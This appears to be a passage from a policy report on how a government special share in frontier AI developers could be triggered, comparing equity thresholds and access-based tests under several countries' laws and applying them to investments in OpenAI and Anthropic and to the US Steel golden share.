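The rules are stricter in "core" sectors, the most sensitive group. An ordinary investor can use the exemption there only if its stake is below 10%. It must also take no part in boards or committees that make important decisions about the sensitive business, and it may not send them written proposals that demand a response by a deadline. Foreign state investors generally cannot use the exemption unless the government has accredited them. In 2025 Japan also excluded investors that a foreign government can compel to help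 it gather information.

In Japan, an exempt investor still has to report its purchase afterwards. This addresses a weakness of the US system, where an investor that gives up its rights to avoid CFIUS often leaves no record. The Japanese government knows which investors have promised to stay passive and can act against any that break the promise. It still has to detect the breach, though, and informal influence such as a monthly phone call to the founder is no easier to detect in Japan than in the United States.

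The Japanese law supports using an equity threshold with an access-based exemption for a special share. The threshold identifies which investors to consider, and the promises they make separate those that want a financial return from those that want something else. The law also sets a 10% limit in core sectors, because a large block of votes matters even if its owner has promised to remain passive.

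American rules on investment abroad have a similar exemption for passive investors. Since January 2025, the Outbound Investment Security Program has required Americans to report some investments in Chinese chip and AI companies and banned others. Purchases of listed shares are exempt, with no maximum percentage. But the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, withdraw the exemption if the investor gets rights beyond standard minority protections. The power to block a sale of all the company's assets is a standard protection, while a board seat presumably goes further. A note that can convert only into listed shares is exempt on the same condition.

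In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a replacement rule to carry out the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Act largely adopts the existing bans and reporting duties, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. The Act still covers an American who buys into a fund knowing that it intends to invest in a restricted company, Pillsbury notes.

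The proposal is open for comment until 7 December 2026, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. The existing rules stay in force until then, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

The outbound rules are meant to stop Americans from helping a foreign company, not to keep the company's secrets from its investors. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) refer to the "intangible benefits" that often come with American money and help companies succeed. Someone who buys existing shares on the Shanghai exchange brings no such benefits, and the money goes to the previous shareholder, so exempting passive purchases of any size makes sense. The outbound rules support a purely access-based trigger, but their reasoning does not carry over to a special share.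 A government protecting a frontier developer would also care about who can outvote the other shareholders, and an exemption with no size limit would let a hostile investor acquire a 24% block.

The current rules use the computing power behind an AI model to help decide which investments they restrict. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports that the Treasury's proposal would also drop these computing thresholds, because the technology is moving too fast for a single benchmark, and would ban investment in any AI system. Percentages of votes don't go out of date in this way, because a majority remains a majority however the models change.

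### Access with an extra condition in Canada

Canada's test is the closest to the American one. The Canadian government can review a foreign investment of any size on national security grounds. In 2024 Parliament amended the Investment Canada Act to require some investors to file before they complete a deal. Parliament left the list of sensitive sectors and the requirement's start date to later regulations.

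The amendments borrow the American phrase "material non-public technical information" but require more than access to it. The investor must gain access to such information or to important assets, or be able to direct their use. It must also gain the power to appoint or nominate a director or senior manager, or another special right named in the regulations. In the United States, either the information or a board seat would be enough to make an investment reviewable.

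Requiring both access to technical information and board rights exempts more harmless deals, such as a director's seat at a company that never shows its board any technical detail. But it also lets an investor receive a company's design files without filing if it gives up its seat. Canada can accept this risk because its government can still review the deal. The holder of a special share might not have that option, and an investor could copy model weights without having a director on the board. The Canadian law therefore supports an access-based trigger, but the charter should make technical information and board rights separate triggers.

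### The same two investors under five laws

The table below applies these laws to the 24% holder and the 2% observer. It assumes that both are private Brazilian funds, that the observer receives no technical files, and that the target is a listed company in a sector that each law treats as sensitive (in Japan, a core sector). In the United States, the company qualifies only because of personal data.

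| Country | 24% of the votes, no other rights | 2% with a board observer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No duty to file; reviewable only if it amounts to control | No duty to file; reviewable |
| Britain | Probably no duty to file; reviewable if it gives material influence | Probably not reviewable |
| Germany | Must notify | Probably not reviewable |
| Japan | Must notify | Must notify |
| Canada | No duty to file under the 2024 test; reviewable | No duty to file under the 2024 test; reviewable |

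Only the Japanese law requires both investors to seek approval before they invest. Its 1% threshold would heavily burden a government that applied it to a whole stock market, but not one that held a special share in a single large developer. If the developer were worth $500 billion, a 1% stake would cost $5 billion, and few investors buy that much at once.

By the same arithmetic, an investor could put $4 billion into that developer, negotiate an observer seat and still stay below the Japanese threshold of 1%. A charter based on the Japanese law should therefore drop the threshold for any investor that gets a seat or technical information, and keep it for those that get only votes.

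## Which test would have caught the investments already made in frontier AI developers?

An access-based trigger would have caught Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in July 2019, and probably Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic by 2024. A threshold of 10% of all shares would have caught all three, but perhaps six years later in Microsoft's case. A threshold of 10% of the votes would have missed Google's and Amazon's investments, because their Anthropic shares carry no ordinary votes.

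Most of these terms became public because two competition authorities demanded documents from the companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied all three partnerships in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a decision on each. The public record is incomplete because the FTC staff anonymised many findings and the CMA removed confidential figures and clauses.

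Applying the US access test to these deals requires two changes. The test has to cover American investors, whom CFIUS does not review, and treat the developers' models as protected technology, as a special share presumably would.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another sum in October 2024, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and investors such as Microsoft received a right to future profits up to a cap rather than ordinary shares. In January 2025, FTC staff still knew of no public disclosure of what kind of ownership Microsoft had.

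A capped right to profits is hard to express as a percentage. The FTC staff mention reports that Microsoft's profits were capped at $92 billion. That would be up to 46% of OpenAI's profits if the company made $200 billion over its lifetime, but less than 5% if it made $2 trillion. A threshold that counted only shares would have treated Microsoft's stake as 0%.

The size of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a company with ordinary shares. The two companies then put the stake at about 27%, counting interests that could convert into shares. That is above both 10% and 25%, although later funding rounds may have reduced the stake.

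The board test would have caught Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at the start. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never did, but an unused right is enough under the US rules. The 2023 agreements did not include this right. In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer, which it gave up in July 2024.

Both rights concerned the board of the nonprofit, while Microsoft's money went into the business the nonprofit controlled. A charter clause about seats on "the company's board" could have missed these rights, so the clause should also cover any body that controls the developer.

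Even a well-drafted clause might have missed Reid Hoffman, who sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023. His OpenAI seat did not come from Microsoft's right to appoint a director, which Microsoft never used. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat, a spokesperson said OpenAI would hold regular meetings to share its progress with stakeholders.

Microsoft also met the test for technical information by January 2023. It had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, including anything related to artificial general intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". The terms the companies announced in October 2025 included rights to model weights.

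Microsoft's part in OpenAI's decisions is less clear. Its formal vetoes under the 2023 agreements were mostly ordinary protections for investors, but the CMA looked at separate consent provisions and found that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's commercial plans. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA redacted the details, so we don't know whether Microsoft refused. A right to be consulted would be enough for the US test, so Microsoft probably met it by January 2023.

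The CMA asked instead whether Microsoft's influence had grown into control. It concluded that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019 but did not control it. The inquiry took 15 months, and OpenAI changed its account during that time. It first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, then told the CMA about Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs. A special shareholder could not wait 15 months for an answer on each funding round, which is a good reason to use triggers that a lawyer can check against a contract.

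But the contracts would not have explained Microsoft's influence over OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft less than an hour before announcing it. Microsoft then hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom had threatened to leave. Altman returned to OpenAI within days. The CMA thought he might not have returned without Microsoft's support, though it gave OpenAI's staff and executives much of the credit. Microsoft had no seat or observer on the board at the time, and no right to appoint anyone to it. Its influence came from its ability to hire OpenAI's whole staff, which neither test measures.

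### Google and Amazon in Anthropic

Google received a 10% stake in Anthropic for $300 million in late 2022, according to *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* (Jackson, 2024). A clause covering stakes of "10% or more" would have applied immediately, while one covering stakes "above 10%" might not have applied until Google's next purchase.

Google's shares in Anthropic had no votes or board rights. But Google also had a side letter, a separate agreement that gave it extra rights, including the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA redacted the list of issues. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) dates the first version of the letter to October 2022 and the latest to August 2024, but it is unclear whether the first version included the right to consult and advise.

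Amazon initially invested in Anthropic through debt, buying notes convertible into non-voting shares for $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes consultation rights much like Google's. Amazon could also raise concerns with Anthropic about significant business issues.

Under the US rules, consulting with or advising people who make decisions about the protected technology counts as "involvement". Some of an AI developer's significant business issues presumably concern its models, so both investors probably met this test.

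The CMA was less concerned about Google's rights because other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. It also found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google in practice, and concluded that Google did not have material influence. The CMA reached no conclusion on Amazon's influence, because Anthropic's British sales and the two companies' combined market share were too small for it to take the case.

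The CMA's reasoning about Google makes sense for influence, since five advisers with different interests may cancel each other out. It does not work for secrecy, because if five investors hear about a model before its release, the information can leak from any of them.

It is harder to tell which investors had access to technical information. The FTC staff found that "multiple" partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technologies, which the staff took to include models, training methods and source code. They studied only three partnerships, so at least one of Google and Amazon must have had such access, but they did not say which. At least one partnership also let the companies exchange employees, and one respondent called embedded staff "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

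Amazon's and Google's stakes became public as Anthropic prepared to list its shares. Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and a later version projected that Amazon would hold 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the listing, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon had converted only some of its notes, and converting them all would have given it 23.8%, just short of a 25% threshold.

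The notes also show that the size of an investment reveals little about the percentage it buys. Amazon can convert its notes into shares at roughly $2.09 or $5.05 each, Technopolis News reports, while Anthropic listed at $83. Similarly, Google bought 10% of Anthropic for $300 million in 2022, but the $10 billion of shares it agreed to buy alongside the listing came to only about 1%.

### SoftBank and a Gulf fund

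Much less is known about the terms that foreign investors received. In October 2024 the Japanese company SoftBank joined a $6.6 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion. The round's investors together bought about 4% of the company, so no new investor could have reached 10%. SoftBank later invested far more and reported a stake of about 11% in December 2025. Its votes, board rights and access to technical information are unknown.

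Press reports also named MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, as a buyer in the October 2024 round. Its stake from that round must have been below 4%, and its rights are unknown too. In January 2025, MGX also became one of the first funders of Stargate, along with SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI. Stargate is a separate company that planned to invest an initial $100 billion in data centres for OpenAI.

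An investor in Stargate owns part of the company that builds the computers, not part of OpenAI, which trains the models. The investor might still learn when OpenAI plans to train a larger model and how much computing power that will need. A veto over OpenAI's own shares would not cover that investor, however large its stake in Stargate. To cover it, the charter would have to extend to companies that the developer sets up with others.

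### The tests compared

The table's percentages are of shares, not votes, and "no" refers to the latest known stake. "Unknown" means the sources above do not settle the point, though a company may have disclosed it elsewhere.

| Investment | 10% | 25% | 50% | Technical information | Board rights | Part in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | Yes, by October 2025 | Yes, by October 2025 | No | Yes, by January 2023 | Yes, July 2019 | Probably, by January 2023 |
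| Google in Anthropic | Yes, late 2022 | No | No | Unknown | No | Probably, by August 2024 |
| Amazon in Anthropic | Yes, by November 2026 | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Probably, by April 2024 |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | Yes, by December 2025 | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| MGX in OpenAI | Not in October 2024 | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The 25% threshold would have caught only Microsoft, and the 50% threshold nobody. Frontier developers have become so valuable that an investor can spend $10 billion and remain a small shareholder. To catch such investors, an equity threshold should be set at 10% or lower and should count notes and profit rights as well as shares.

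If the thresholds had counted votes, Google and Amazon would have stayed at zero, but a company owned by Anthropic's founders would have exceeded 50%. It was due to have 50.1% of the votes after the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). A government that wanted to watch outside investors would instead have gained a veto over the founders, unless the charter exempted them.

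The access test did better, mainly because it covers rights that investors negotiate at the start. In practice, though, a government that relied on public information would have taken years to find out about Google's and Microsoft's rights. The CMA learned about Google's side letter on 18 April 2024, about 18 months after the companies signed the first version, and only because it was investigating Amazon. Microsoft's unused right to appoint a director dated from 2019, and the CMA's decision describing it came out in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about these rights from the start, so an access-based trigger needs a duty on the company to report them.

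The table probably also makes the access test look more effective than it would have been. If the trigger had existed in 2022, Google might have avoided it by giving up its consultation rights, as G42 gave up its votes in Cerebras. Giving up those rights could still have been useful if Google had then learned less about Anthropic. But Google was also one of Anthropic's main suppliers, so its engineers would have kept talking to Anthropic's.

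### Access without shares

The CMA found a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, most of it technical and related to their contracts for computing and distribution. Google did not need to own shares to have those conversations. Amazon licenses Anthropic's models for use in its own services and sells access to them through its cloud platform. Both arrangements could continue if Amazon sold all its shares.

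These contracts have become larger than the investments. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, while Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

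Cloud companies can also learn a lot by serving a developer. The FTC staff quote one company that called its partnership a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

A special share could cover more of this than CFIUS can, because a charter may require consent for a contract as easily as for a share issue. But the veto could spread to ordinary business. Anthropic sells through several cloud platforms, and a government that had to approve every hosting agreement would in effect control its sales. It would be better to limit the clause to contracts that hand over something the company can't take back, such as a usable copy of the weights. That would cover Microsoft's licence, but not a contract that only lets a customer send prompts to a model.

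### Foreign investors or all investors?

Microsoft, Google and Amazon are American, so CFIUS could not have reviewed their investments even if they had bought half of each developer. A special share that copied the foreign investor rule would not cover them either. It would cover SoftBank and MGX, but we know much less about their rights.

If the government is worried about espionage by other states, a foreign-only rule is reasonable. It also lets the developer raise money from American investors without seeking permission. But it would miss Microsoft's licence, the largest known transfer of frontier AI technology to an investor. That makes little sense if the government wants to know who holds the most capable models. Someone could steal a copy of the weights even from an American data centre, and the copy's holder might later merge with another company or move it abroad.

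A serious argument against covering American investors is that a veto would let officials decide which of Microsoft, Google and Amazon could work with OpenAI and which with Anthropic. All three develop their own AI models and compete to supply the developers. An administration could reward a company it liked, or delay a funding round until a developer agreed to an unrelated demand. That would be worse than a slow CFIUS review, because foreign investors supply a small part of the money available to these developers, while the American cloud companies are among the few that can provide both the cash and the chips.

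The three partnerships suggest that a government can't rely on competition law to deal with domestic investors and use the special share only for foreign ones. The FTC staff reached no legal conclusion about any of the partnerships, and none of the CMA's inquiries led to an in-depth investigation. The CMA had not thought Microsoft's 2019 investment worth investigating because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain, and by the time it took an interest, the deadline had passed. Because these authorities are concerned with competition, they would also have no reason to object to an investor that received the weights and protected them badly, as long as its rivals could still compete.

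The best compromise is probably to decide who needs consent separately for each right. Anyone receiving a copy of the weights should need consent, whatever their nationality, because the risk comes from the copy. Consultation rights and observer seats should need consent only for foreign investors. Otherwise Google, Amazon and other investors with similar rights would have needed the government's consent to advise Anthropic.

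Equity thresholds are harder to divide in this way, because a buyer the government has approved can later sell its shares. The charter could exempt American holders and require consent when a foreign investor buys a large block from one of them. This matters at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google together own about 28%.

### After a stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a price that valued Amazon's and Google's stakes at more than $300 billion combined, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A listing changes what each kind of trigger is likely to catch.

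Investors in private companies often negotiate information rights and observer seats that end when the company lists. It is unclear whether Amazon's and Google's consultation rights ended this way. A listed company also has a reason to tell individual shareholders less, because in the United States it must generally publish any important news it gives one of them privately, unless that shareholder has agreed to keep it confidential. Access-based triggers may therefore fire less often after a listing, except for large partners that keep their contracts.

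Stakes bought on the open market can grow, and Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares become ordinary voting shares when sold. If Amazon sold its whole stake to a single foreign fund, the fund would hold voting shares without needing an agreement with Anthropic. An access test would miss that sale, but a 10% threshold would catch it.

For now, such a buyer could not outvote the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. On this reading, the Long-Term Benefit Trust takes over once enough of them leave. The Trust is an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. A large shareholder might find it easier to press its case with trustees than with founders who hold a majority of the votes. An equity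 threshold that seems unnecessary at the listing could therefore become important ten years later, when it would be much harder to add to the charter because a hostile shareholder might already have enough votes to oppose it.

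## What changes when a review test becomes a right attached to a share?

A special share gives the government a veto that can cover American investors as well as foreign ones, and the company must ask the government before it acts. But the share lacks the deadlines and limits that Congress wrote into CFIUS review, unless the company's charter adds them.

| | CFIUS review | Special share |
|---|---|---|
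| Source of power | A statute, section 721 of the Defense Production Act | The company's charter |
| Who must come forward | Usually nobody, though the parties must file some deals | The company, before it acts |
| Deadline | Set by law for each stage | None, unless the charter sets one |
| Conditions | Must address a national security concern | Anything the government asks for, unless the charter limits it |
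| Secrecy | The law keeps cases confidential | The charter is public, but requests for consent may not be |
| Remedy | Fines, or an order to block or undo the deal | A court order to stop or undo the act |
| Court review | Courts can review the procedure but not the President's finding of a threat | Courts can decide whether the charter required consent |

The government gains most from the company's duty to ask it first. CFIUS has to search for unreported deals, but a company always knows when it is about to give an investor a board observer seat.

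If the charter requires the government's written consent but sets no deadline, not replying has the same effect as refusing. A developer could lose a funding round while waiting for an answer.

A special shareholder also has more freedom to bargain. CFIUS conditions have to resolve a security concern that the deal raises, but a shareholder that can refuse for any reason can demand anything in return for its consent.

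The main precedent for court review of CFIUS decisions is *Ralls*. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. An appeals court held in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it, but the court would not second-guess the finding of a threat. If the government held a special share instead, a court would read the charter much as it reads any other corporate document, and could decide whether an observer seat needed the government's consent. But if the charter listed no grounds for refusing consent, the court would have little basis for calling a refusal wrong.

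### How the US Steel share came about

The US government acquired its first golden share through a CFIUS case. In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for US Steel, about 40% above the market price. The United Steelworkers union opposed the deal, as did President Biden and then-candidate Donald Trump. CFIUS found a threat to national security but could not agree on conditions, and Biden blocked the deal on 3 January 2025.

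Trump ordered a new review in April and changed Biden's order on 13 June. The new version, the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, still prohibited the deal unless the companies signed a national security agreement and kept to it. They signed, and the purchase closed on 18 June.

The agreement commits Nippon Steel to invest $11 billion in US Steel and to put American citizens on its board and in key management roles. The text is not public, so the law firm Weil relied on a company press release for the government's rights. Another law firm, Cravath, cites media reports that the agreement required US Steel to issue a single "Class G" share (G for gold). The government cannot sell the share and gets no economic benefit from it, but it can appoint one director and veto certain acts.

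CFIUS could have put the vetoes in the agreement alone. A former Justice Department official told S&P Global that he knew of no earlier case of a company issuing stock to the US government, and that he thought the share was mainly a "hook" for appointing the director. Fortune (2025) reported that Nippon Steel's head, Eiji Hashimoto, said the share had been his company's idea and would not constrain it. He had an interest in saying so, because the share had just helped him win a deal that two presidents had opposed.

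The agreement makes the share much stronger, because if US Steel broke the agreement, the President's prohibition would apply again and Nippon Steel could in principle have to give up the company. An American AI developer with no foreign buyer would not face that threat, so the government would have to rely on the charter or on a separate contract.

### The acts that need consent

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the relevant article of the June 2025 charter. Without written consent, US Steel may not:

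- change its charter, with one exception
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home outside the United States
- reduce or delay the investment it has promised
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before June 2027, or any other production site before June 2035, except in an emergency or for a temporary idling
- reject the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade actions
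- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers
- let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a published index
- accept direct financial aid from the Japanese government, with exceptions for ordinary commercial loans and research in Japan
- cut employees' base salaries before June 2030
- make material changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel in the United States, unless they are meant to benefit the company

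All ten items are actions by the company. None depends on what percentage an investor holds, what information it may see or whether it has a board seat. The item on Japanese aid comes closest, but it would apply even if Japan received no information about the business in return.

This is because Nippon Steel bought the whole company, so US Steel had no other shareholders for the government to worry about, and CFIUS had already reviewed Nippon Steel itself. The US Steel charter is therefore a useful model for forbidding a company to act without consent, but it is not evidence against using access as a trigger.

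A Russian golden share is a closer precedent. According to Fortune, the search company Yandex gave one in 2019 to a "Public Interest Foundation" that outsiders saw as a proxy for the government and that could temporarily replace Yandex's managers. The foundation could also stop any investor from reaching a 10% stake, and a board committee that included its nominees had to approve transfers of important intellectual property. The arrangement therefore combined an equity threshold with control over who received the technology, though few American companies would want to copy its other terms.

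### Whose consent?

While Donald Trump is President, the US Steel charter requires consent from him or someone he designates. At any other time, it requires consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told reporters that the power belonged to whoever was president, but Spotlight PA (2025) points out that the charter's wording is specific to Trump.

In November 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) passed the consent powers to William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce official. It also appointed David Shapiro to a board seat that the companies had described as one for an "independent" director. Shapiro may be independent of Nippon Steel, but he is a Commerce lawyer and so works for the government.

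The letter refers to a sixth version of the charter, so the list of acts may have changed since June. It places the government's powers in the same article as the right to elect the director, which presumably sets out the terms of the Class G share.

A government director on an AI developer's board may see a proposed observer agreement before anyone signs it, which would help the government find out whether the company was asking for consent when it should. But the director would also give the government the kind of regular view of the board's business that the US access test treats as sensitive when a foreign investor has it.

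### Granite City

The government used its position within three months. In early September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel at its Granite City plant in Illinois in November. According to Fortune (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the company's chief executive and said that he would not allow it and that Trump would use the golden share. On 19 September the company reversed its decision.

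The White House said only that it blocked US Steel's plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). The *Harvard Law Review*'s *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (2026) overstates what happened. It treats the episode as an exercise of the veto and writes that 800 employees would soon have been out of work, but US Steel had said it would neither lay off those workers nor reduce their pay.

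The threat also meant that nobody had to decide whether the plan broke the charter, and no court ruled on it. The charter bans "idling" the plant but allows a "temporary idling". A plant that processes no steel while its workers stay on full pay sounds idle, but US Steel said it was fully complying with the agreement. The union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out".

In December the company announced that it would restart one of the plant's blast furnaces. U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (2025) attributes the restart to customer demand, and SMM's *US Steel Restarts Blast Furnace at Granite City Works* (2025) reports that the company called the decision unrelated to the share. That may be true, but a company that had just given in to the White House would have reasons to say so even if it were false.

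No other intervention under the share appears to have become public, but the share still affects the company's dealings with others. When US Steel negotiated with its union in 2026, labour experts told Bloomberg Law that the vetoes gave the union protections it would otherwise have had to bargain for. They also thought the company might hesitate to agree to higher wages, because it could no longer freely cut its investment in a downturn. The report, reposted as Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), adds that nothing in the arrangement stops US Steel from moving work to non-union plants, which was one of the union's main fears about the takeover.

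### An observer seat is a contract

Many special shares protect against mergers and changes to the company's constitution, which usually go to a shareholder vote anyway. Shareholders rarely vote on an observer seat, which the chief executive usually grants by signing an agreement with the investor. A technical briefing may need only an email from an engineer. A special share that counted only in shareholder votes would give the government no say in these decisions.

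The charter must therefore forbid the company itself from granting these rights without consent. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, allows this. It puts the board in charge of the business unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. It also lets the charter limit the powers of the company and its directors, and attach special rights to a class of shares. The US Steel charter takes this approach and covers acts the company takes "directly or indirectly", which should make it harder to grant a right through a subsidiary.

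Adding the clause to an existing charter normally takes a board resolution and the votes of a majority of the outstanding shares. At Anthropic, the founders' company holds a majority of the votes, so it could probably decide the shareholder vote alone. If the charter already lets the board create new classes of preferred shares, the board may be able to issue the special share without another shareholder vote.

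Since 2024 Delaware has also let companies grant such vetoes by contract with a shareholder. This is simpler, but the charter has priority if the two conflict, and breaching the contract doesn't make the company's act invalid, though breaching the charter might.

Two kinds of access need separate treatment because the company doesn't grant them:

- **Elected directors.** An investor with enough votes can elect its own nominee without any agreement with management. The charter could deal with this by making the government's consent a qualification for anyone whom a large investor nominates.
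- **Inspection rights.** Delaware shareholders with a proper purpose can demand to see certain company records, and can sue if the company refuses. Technical files would rarely be among them, and courts can impose confidentiality, so this is a small gap.

### When the company grants a right anyway

The US Steel charter declares any act without the required consent void from the start. In a 2018 case about a company called CompoSecure, the Delaware Supreme Court held that if a sales contract fell under a similar clause, nothing the company did afterwards could make it valid. But CompoSecure was a limited liability company, and the courts give owners of such companies more freedom to write their own rules than they give owners of corporations.

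For a corporation, the outcome is less certain. Under Delaware law, a corporation's act is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to do it. A shareholder can sue to stop the act. The court can then set aside a contract if that is fair and everyone who signed it is a party to the case, and it can order compensation for the other side. An investor that had paid for an observer seat might therefore lose the seat and get some money back. It would struggle to claim it didn't know about the veto, since charters are public and investors' lawyers read them.

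Voiding the transaction is a decent remedy if the investor gained a board right, but a poor one if it gained technical information. A court can remove an observer from the boardroom, and it may be able to cancel shares that the company issued in breach of its charter. But it can't make an investor forget a briefing, and an order to delete copied model weights works only if the investor is honest or the government can check every computer the investor uses.

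The government therefore needs a way to deter the company beforehand. An officer who knowingly breaks the charter may be liable, but any damages would normally go to the company rather than the government. A separate agreement could set fixed penalties and require the company to report each proposed grant. US Steel's security agreement is backed by a federal statute and the threat of losing the deal. An AI developer's special share would need at least a contractual substitute for that backing.

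### Why ownership limits need different machinery

A fund can buy 12% of a listed developer from other shareholders without any act by the developer. A charter that restricts only the company's own acts therefore can't enforce an equity threshold against such a purchase.

The British defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce solve the problem in their constitutions, which limit any one foreign investor, or foreign investors acting together, to 15% of the votes. If an investor goes over the limit, the directors can make it sell the excess. The British government holds a special share in each company, which prevents the other shareholders from changing the limit without its consent, but it does not approve each purchase.

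Setting the same limit for every buyer has worked for companies with thousands of shareholders, and it is much easier to run than a system in which officials examine each buyer. But it is rigid, because it treats a Canadian pension fund and a hostile state alike.

Delaware also allows ownership limits, but a new limit doesn't bind shares the company has already issued unless their holders agreed to it or voted for it. If a developer adopted a 10% limit after listing, the limit could bind some shares and not others, and buyers on the stock exchange might not know which they were getting. The company would do better to adopt the limit before it sells shares to the public. An access-based trigger avoids this problem because it binds the company rather than the shares.

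### When a foreign government holds the share

A special share can amount to control under the CFIUS rules, so a foreign government that obtained one in an American developer might itself need clearance. An access-based veto would make this more likely, because eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* lists a company's policies on how it treats its nonpublic technical information among the important matters used to define control. If Britain held a share that let it decide which investors could see a developer's unpublished model designs, CFIUS could well conclude that Britain controlled the developer, and Britain's status as an excepted state would not help.

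To avoid this result, a foreign government could take a right to be told about new investors rather than a right to veto them, though it would still have to check the access test.

### Elf and the Belgian pipelines

The European Union's Court of Justice has ruled for more than twenty years on which golden shares are precise enough to be lawful. Its rulings don't bind the United States, but two judgments from 4 June 2002 are a good test for anyone drafting such a share.

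France held a special share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Anyone who wanted to hold more than 10%, 20% or a third of the company's shares or votes needed a minister's approval, and the government could oppose the sale of several important subsidiaries. The court accepted that France could legitimately protect its oil supply in a crisis, but it struck down the arrangement because investors could not know when the minister would refuse.

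Belgium held special shares in two gas companies. Its energy minister could oppose the sale of pipelines and other strategic assets, and could overturn management decisions that conflicted with national energy policy. The court upheld these powers for several reasons:

- The companies could act without prior approval, and the government had to take the initiative to stop them.
- The minister had to meet strict time limits.
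- The powers covered only certain decisions about strategic assets.
- The minister could intervene only if energy policy was at risk, had to give reasons, and could be challenged in court.

Elf's triggers were clear, since they were figures such as 10%, but the veto that followed was unexplained. Under that combination, investors know exactly when an official can block them but not on what grounds, which limits the certainty that supporters of equity thresholds often praise.

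The US Steel charter has much the same weakness and would probably fail the European test. It defines some triggers precisely, such as a price below 85% of an index, but its article on consent sets no deadline, lists no grounds for refusal and does not require reasons.

A special share in an AI developer could follow the Belgian model only in part. Belgium could safely wait until after a sale to object because a pipeline stays where it is. Model weights can be copied and moved, so the government would need to consent before the company gave anyone a copy. To grant an observer seat, however, the company could notify the government and go ahead unless the government objected within, for instance, 30 days.

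The European court also rejected the argument that a state which uses a charter is simply a shareholder like any other. Britain made this argument in 2003 to defend its special share in the airport operator BAA, whose articles capped any holding at 15% of the votes. The court found that the restrictions did not come from the normal operation of company law. That seems right, as no ordinary investor could have obtained such a share.

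### The argument over political use

The strongest objection to government shares is that officials will use them to get things that have nothing to do with security. R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, supports this with three European cases:

- In Germany, the state kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom, which lobbied to protect its old copper network while the country fell behind on broadband.
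- At Airbus, French and German leaders negotiated over where job cuts would fall after the A380 airliner ran two years late.
- In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, so that it could defeat a shareholder resolution that would have reduced its voting power.

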